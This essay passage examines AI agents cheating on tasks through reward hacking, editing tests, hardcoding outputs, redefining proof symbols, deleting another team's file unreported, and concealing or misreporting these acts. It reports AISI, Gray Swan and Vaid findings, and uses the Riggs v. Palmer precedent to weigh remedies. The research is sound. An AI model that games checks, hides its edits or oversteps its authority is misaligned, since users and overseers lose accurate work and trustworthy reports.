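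AISI then asked the models about what they had done. They did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the rules had allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. These answers are weak evidence either way, because they came after the event and may not reflect what led to the action.

What a model writes before it acts is better evidence. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions it treated as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct is hard to describe as a misunderstanding, but Claude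 Mythos Preview may have misjudged how far the rules went, or may have been making an excuse.

These cases show that an agent can identify a rule and then break it, but not how often that happens. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating step, and written reasoning can leave out what produced an action.

### Cheating learned in training

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to exploit flawed tests in real coding exercises, the kind Anthropic used to train its products, later misbehaved in unrelated settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise that study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and report some of the same effect in their own training exercises.

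This is only indirect evidence about understanding. A model that had learned only how to pass certain tests would have no obvious reason to behave worse in unrelated conversations. The wider change suggests that training had linked the exploits to misconduct in general, which would require the model to represent them as something its developers did not want. But that is an inference from behaviour, and the model might instead have learned to pursue whatever looks like success, without distinguishing permitted from forbidden methods.

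### Cheating rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

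The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
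| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates show that making a model capable does not inevitably make it cheat. AISI similarly found no clear link between capability and attempted cheating, and attributes much of the difference to how developers train their models.

The percentages measure only what agents did, so they don't show what the agents understood. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent may have known that nobody would want that, or it may never have considered who was using the file.

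Cheating rates from different organisations are also hard to compare. NIST, the American standards institute, warns that its counts cover what its log-analysis tool detected and don't measure how a model behaves in general. Kouremetis notes that NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs it examined from one cybersecurity benchmark, while 37.1% of all passes in his own baseline runs involved cheating.

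### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's rate of reward hacking also depends on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on *ImpossibleBench* problems, each with a faulty test. The instructions told every agent not to edit the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. This left much less room for misunderstanding than the looser prompts Zhong and colleagues had tried.

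| What a gpt-5.6-luna agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rates come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The 34% figure shows that many agents cheated despite seeing a rejection, but not that the rejected example caused them to. In other experiments in the series, between 32% and 44% of agents cheated with no cheat to copy, for instance after reading that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. The audit result is stronger evidence of copying, because the note also said that the teammate had received a penalty.

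Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may have treated the mark of acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. If so, they understood the rule's wording but wrongly inferred from practice that the people in charge did not mean it, much as drivers do with a speed limit that nobody enforces. Alternatively, the teammate's code may have shown them how to pass.

Both effects probably contributed. When a note told the models that the test was faulty, cheating by an older model, gpt-4.1, fell from 86% to 44%, which suggests that acceptance had affected its behavior. But cheating by gpt-5.6-luna fell only from 95% to 81%. An agent that has been told the test is wrong and instructed not to write code around it has little reason to think the user wants a pass.

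Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It still had a 4.1% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, so good conduct in one kind of task does not guarantee good conduct in others.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents with no marks of acceptance, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when those networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

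Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to change what a theorem's symbols meant, so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true while its text stayed the same. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and reused the method. The first agent had recorded its discovery as a breakthrough worth keeping for future runs. It might have written the same note whether it mistook the trick for legitimate mathematics or recognised it as a way round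 the checker.

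## What the murderer-heir precedent offers for instructing AI agents

Some legal scholars think lawyers' methods could help AI systems do what people mean. They have mostly started from contract law, Dworkin's theory of judging and the duties of employees, although *Riggs* looks like a natural starting point.

### Proposals to borrow from law

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) gives an early version of the idea, comparing an instruction with a contract. Just as people who sign a contract cannot foresee everything that may happen while it lasts, a developer cannot list the best action for every situation an AI system may meet. In one of Nay's examples, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball while a human judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

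Lawmakers deal with the unforeseen partly by using standards instead of rules. A driver who obeys a 60 mph speed limit may get a dying passenger to hospital too late, whereas a standard of reasonable driving allows for the emergency. Nay also mentions "catalogs", legal commands that list particular cases and end with words such as "and the like". Residual clauses in slayer statutes use much the same technique.

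A standard still needs someone to apply it. People know roughly what reasonable driving is because courts have ruled on it many times. Nay wants AI systems to learn from such rulings but would let only humans set new legal precedents. The article also does not cover enforcing the law against AI systems. Both limits are sensible, but they leave out much of what mattered in *Riggs*. Judge Earl had no New York precedent to apply, and Francis Palmer's daughters needed a court that could stop their nephew, regardless of what he knew about the law.

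*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2025) compares AI models with judges and makes the fullest use of Dworkin. Dworkin's judge looks for interpretations that fit past decisions, which Caputo likens to a model's initial training on a huge body of text. The judge then chooses the morally best one, which Caputo likens to Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model on feedback about how well its answers follow written principles. The match is loose, as Caputo admits. Dworkin's judge rejects interpretations that express no principle of justice, while a model in initial training absorbs patterns from nearly everything.

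Caputo also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on little more than the principle that it should do what is good for humanity. The model recognised harmful answers better than one trained on human ratings, but the researchers warned that such a principle "simply leaves the interpretation" to the AI system. To address this, Caputo proposes ranking the principles and attaching decided cases to them, as courts do. People would discuss how a principle applies to many slightly different situations, and developers would train models on their answers.

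In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should obey the law's content, use its methods of interpretation, and work within structures borrowed from it. Employees, for example, sometimes have a legal duty to ask their employer what an instruction means. They cite Dworkin for the view that moral principles such as fairness should guide interpretation, but don't take a side between him and H. L. A. Hart. They doubt that AI systems can yet do the moral reasoning that Dworkin's approach requires. Caputo was more hopeful in 2025 about models' ability to reason from principles.

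Neither article builds on *Riggs*. Caputo's example of a hard case from *Law's Empire* is the English case *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. Any lesson from *Riggs* for AI agents is therefore an inference from the case and from the experiments on agents, and these authors might not accept it.

One such lesson counts against part of the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, who hope that accepted methods of legal reasoning will help AI systems respect the spirit of a rule as well as its letter. Earl and Gray both used accepted methods, and for thirty years most American courts that considered the question used such methods to let killers inherit. Training an agent to reason like a lawyer therefore does not determine whether it will reason like Earl or like Gray. Developers would also have to choose between the methods, and Kolt and colleagues leave that choice open.

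They do suggest some narrower rules that an agent could borrow. Lawyers may not bring frivolous claims, and judges should avoid absurd readings of statutes. For the second, they cite an 1868 U.S. Supreme Court decision, presumably *United States v. Kirby*, which relied on the same Bologna statute about drawing blood that Earl later used in *Riggs*.

### Obeying a rule and predicting a penalty

Kolt and colleagues also discuss an agent's reason for obeying. Hart distinguished people who accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, which he called the internal point of view, from people who only want to avoid its penalties. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had described an extreme version of the second attitude in his "bad man", who cares about the law only to know what courts will do to him. O'Keefe et al. (2025) discuss the same contrast in *Law-Following AI*. Nay places the idea of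 learning from law in the tradition of Holmes, who treated law as a prediction of what courts will decide.

An agent can learn what a legal rule means by predicting how courts will apply it, but such predictions are a poor reason to obey the rule. After the Nebraska court reversed its position in 1894, any competent lawyer there could have told Holmes's bad man that a killer might inherit from a victim who left no will. In New York he would have learned the opposite. An agent that only predicts which results its overseers will accept is in a similar position, because it has no reason to avoid an exploit that they will probably miss. Most of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, which is consistent with this, although they may have taken the acceptance for permission.

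An agent with something like the internal point of view would not edit a test just because nobody was checking. It is much less clear how to train that attitude or tell it from a good imitation, and Kolt and colleagues list this as an open question.

### What developers tell their models about intention

Developers already publish rules for how their models should interpret instructions, but Kolt and colleagues find the earlier ones lacking in detail. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude contained values that could conflict and gave little guidance on resolving those conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, its account of how its models should behave, ranked instructions in a "chain of command" but explained a principle like fairness with only a few short scenarios.

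Both companies have since written about intention more directly. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to consider the purpose and context of an instruction as well as its wording, but not to make unfounded assumptions or replace the user's judgement with their own. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. It also warns that when a long task runs into obstacles, Claude should avoid motivated reasoning in favour of cheating and should not decide too readily that a safeguard does not apply. Anthropic would much rather Claude report that it cannot do a task than get round a safeguard.

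These rules combine Earl's concern for purpose with some of Gray's caution. *Riggs* best supports the warning about motivated reasoning, because an heir who wants the farm should not be the one to decide what the statute of wills means. The cheating rates of late 2026 show that publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it.

### An agent that edits a test

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders over $100. A fault in its program makes it charge the full $200 for a $200 order instead of $180, so one of the program's 40 tests fails. The owner tells a coding agent to make all the tests pass. The agent cannot find the fault, so it changes the test to expect $200. All 40 tests now pass, but the shop still overcharges customers.

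Using Earl's interpretive argument, the owner could say that the instruction never covered changing the test's expected price. Programmers keep tests to find faults, and a test rewritten to match a faulty program can no longer reveal the fault. Judge Hand had similar evidence in *Gregory*, where a literal reading of one provision would have largely defeated another. If someone had asked the owner about the change in advance, the answer would have been obvious.

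But suppose the shop had stopped giving the discount on orders under $250 last month and nobody had updated the test. Then $200 is the right price, and the owner needs the test edited. The instruction and the edit are the same in both cases, and the only difference is a fact about the shop's prices. On the interpretive answer, the agent must therefore work out why the owner gave the instruction and then look for evidence about the price. Its overseers must give it access to that evidence, and someone must be available to answer its questions if the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

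The developer could instead give the agent a standing principle that it must not change what a test expects without the user's permission. This would be easier to apply, because the agent would only have to recognise a test and obey the rule, without knowing anything about discounts. The principle follows the milder form of Earl's override argument, in which a new instruction leaves existing rules in force unless it clearly repeals them. The user could still lift the rule by telling the agent that the test is out of date. For tests that protect other people, such as checks on the dose from a medical device, the developer might want a rule that no ordinary user can lift.

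This answer gives the overseers more work. They must write the rule before the problem arises, rank it against users' instructions, decide on the exceptions and expect agents to find a way round it. For example, the agent could leave the test alone and add a line to the program that charges $180 whenever an order comes to exactly $200. The test would pass, but a customer with a $210 order would still pay too much. A list of forbidden methods has the same weakness as the early slayer statutes and can be remedied in a similar way, with a general clause against passing a test in any other way that defeats its purpose.

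That clause makes the agent interpret purposes again, but only for tests. Caputo's decided cases could help here. Developers could collect examples that differ in one fact, such as whether the test is out of date or whether the user has allowed edits, and record what experienced programmers think the agent should do in each.

The remaining answer is modeled on the constructive trust. The overseers let the agent's result stand but deny the agent any credit for it, which during training means giving no reward for the pass. The agent does not need to understand the owner, but the overseers must be able to detect what the agent did, for instance by keeping a copy of the original tests and running the finished program against them.

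Withholding the reward may not be enough to discourage editing. Suppose a pass earns one point in training and an edited test earns nothing if the overseers catch it. If an honest report that the fault remains also earns nothing, then editing is the better choice whenever there is any chance of escaping detection. The overseers can change this by deducting a point for each edit they catch, or by giving something for honest reports, say 0.2 points. The average scores are:

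| Share of edits caught | Edit, no points if caught | Edit, one point deducted if caught | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

Rewarding honesty is enough to make editing the worse choice when the overseers catch 90% of edits, but they need the deduction as well when they catch only half. A killer who loses an inheritance under a slayer rule also faces prison, so the rule does not have to deter killing by itself. An agent in training faces no separate penalty unless its overseers add one.

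Imperfect detection could also teach the agent to hide its edits better, because the only edits that earn a reward in training are the ones the overseers miss. Courts face a milder version of this problem. Killers who avoid suspicion do inherit, but later killers are not trained on thousands of successful examples.

Other people may also rely on the result before anyone checks it. A colleague who sees 40 passing tests may release the program to customers, much as an innocent buyer may pay for a farm that a murderer inherited. Denying the agent its reward afterwards does not help the customers who paid too much. When the agent is doing real work rather than training, the overseers need to run the original tests before anyone uses the program.

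### Elmer understood his grandfather

Elmer Palmer probably knew his grandfather's wishes better than any judge did, and he killed him largely because of them. Explaining those wishes to him more carefully would not have helped. *Riggs* is an example of a judge interpreting well after a claimant who fully understood the situation had behaved terribly.

Improving AI agents' grasp of human intentions, which some people hope will make them safe, will not restrain an agent that has learned to pass tests regardless of what the user wants. *Loopholes* explains that using a loophole requires understanding other people's goals.

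Caputo's comparison with judges works best for models that assess other models' answers, since they normally gain nothing from the verdict. Caputo had mainly chatbots in mind but expects the comparison to hold for agents too. That is doubtful for the coding agent, because it decides what the instruction to make the tests pass allows and also gets the credit if they pass. Elmer Palmer would have been in a similar position if he had ruled on his own claim to the inheritance.

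The law usually separates the roles of party and judge. In *Riggs*, Earl mentioned Blackstone's example of a lord of the manor who could not try his own case. Developers can similarly have a person or another model with no stake in the result decide whether an edit is legitimate. The coding agent would propose and explain the change, and the reviewer would look at the price list.

This helps only if the reviewer is reliable. Caputo calls using one model to supervise another "alignment by proxy" and points out that developers then have two models to align. Models can also disagree about what a rule requires, as He and colleagues found. Still, a reviewer with no reward at stake has less reason than the agent that wrote the code to accept a convenient reading, just as Earl had less reason than Elmer.

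### Wrongs, profits and the time to decide

The no-profit maxim depends on finding an act that is wrong regardless of who profits, as murder is wrong whoever inherits. Editing a test is not such an act, because programmers do it every day. DeepMind compares specification gaming with a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. Schools have rules against copying, so everyone can identify the student's wrong without first deciding who deserves the mark. Nobody had made a comparable rule for the boat that circled in a lagoon collecting points. Its behavior resembles Evelyn Gregory's tax plan more than Elmer's crime, and the sensible response was to correct the scoring.

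A developer can make an action wrong by forbidding it in advance, as with the rule against changing tests. Dishonesty can also provide the wrong that the maxim requires. Suppose one agent edits the shop's test and tells the owner so, while another makes the same edit and reports that it has repaired the discount. The first may have misunderstood the task, and the owner can quickly reverse the change. The second has also made a false statement, which is wrong whatever the instruction meant, so the maxim applies to it much more easily.

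What counts as profit is less clear for an AI agent than for Elmer, who wanted the farm and could have lived on it. A reward in training is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model. After training, completing a task may not change the model at all. Preventing unjust enrichment, one of the main reasons for slayer rules, therefore hardly applies to the agent. The stronger reason for withholding a reward is to change how the model behaves in future.

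The company that supplies the agent can profit in the ordinary sense. If it charges the shop $5 for every completed task, it earns $5 from the edited test. The company did not edit the test, but a contract that denies payment for such results would give the company a reason to prevent them. That would be a familiar use of the maxim, applied to a business that can own money and respond to losing it.

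The two situations also differ in timing. The Court of Appeals ruled more than seven years after the murder, with evidence from a trial and arguments from both sides. An agent may decide within seconds without hearing from anyone, and thousands of copies may then make the same mistake. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators wrote most laws for people with ordinary human limits and expected only partial enforcement. An agent that applied those laws quickly and without exceptions could cause harm that the legislators never considered.

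Developers have some advantages over courts, however. They can give an agent the same task a thousand times, change one sentence in the instruction and compare the results, while the court in Riggs could not find out what Elmer Palmer would have done under a different statute. Developers can also rewrite a rule that works badly in an afternoon. Judges who disliked letting killers inherit often waited years for a legislature to act.

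### Gray's worry about an agent's judgement

Judge Gray feared that judges who departed from the statute would end up rewriting Francis's will. The same worry applies to an agent that may set aside a user's words. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete all customer records more than seven years old, and one of them belongs to the company's largest customer. The agent concludes that nobody could have wanted to lose that record and keeps it. But the company had promised its customers that it would delete everything after seven years, so the literal reading was correct.

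Gray's argument is in one way stronger here than it was in *Riggs*, because reading the instruction literally protects the company, which wrote it and is relying on the agent to carry it out. In *Riggs*, a literal reading of the statute would have protected Elmer, who had no claim to protection. The company can also check the agent's work against the exact words afterwards. If the agent may act on its own idea of what the company meant, the company has to check every deletion against a purpose it may never have written down.

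Mistakes can be more serious than failing to delete something. GPT-4 locked a couple in a lift to protect them from a virus, whereas an agent that read its instructions more literally would have taken them to the lobby.

A possible reply is that the no-profit maxim only withholds a gain. Earl's court refused Elmer a benefit, but did not let anyone do something new to him in the name of Francis's wishes. An agent could use the maxim in the same limited way, as a reason not to accept a passing result that it could get only by defeating the test. The maxim would then never permit the agent to do something the user had not authorised. The agent would only stop and tell the user that the fault remained.

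This reply is strong because the two kinds of error usually do very different amounts of harm. If the agent stops when the owner would have let it edit the test, the owner loses a few minutes answering a question. If it edits the test when the owner wanted a repair, customers may overpay for months. Employees' duty to ask for clarification rests on similar reasoning. Agents also seem able to learn to stop readily, since two OpenAI models cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues gave them that option.

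The reply works less well when stopping has consequences of its own. The New York court could not simply refuse Elmer the farm, because somebody had to own it. An agent would face a similar problem if its job were to keep a hospital's ordering system running overnight and it could do so only by switching off a faulty security check. Carrying on would expose the system to attack, but stopping might leave the wards short of supplies. The maxim rules out neither choice, so somebody has to decide in advance which the agent should prefer or be awake to decide at the time.

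The agent must also be able to recognise an improper gain before it can apply the maxim. The maxim doesn't define one, so the agent has to do the same interpretation that the reply was supposed to avoid. Suppose the agent replaces 300 lines of faulty code with one call to a well-tested library. This saves the agent a great deal of work, but the owner would be delighted. An agent that rejected every easy solution as an improper gain would be useless, but it would go back to editing tests if it accepted them all.

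The reply fails most clearly when an agent applies the maxim to somebody else. An agent preparing a tax return might decide that its client is exploiting an unintended gap in the tax code and leave out a deduction that the law allows. An agent that finds a test edited by a colleague might restore the original and undo a legitimate correction. Each might say it was only withholding an improper gain, but each has imposed its own judgement on a person who never agreed to it. The New York court could take the farm from Elmer because the law gave it authority over the dispute, and only after it had heard both sides. An agent has no such authority, so it should apply the maxim only to its own results and report any suspicions about other people's results to someone who can investigate.
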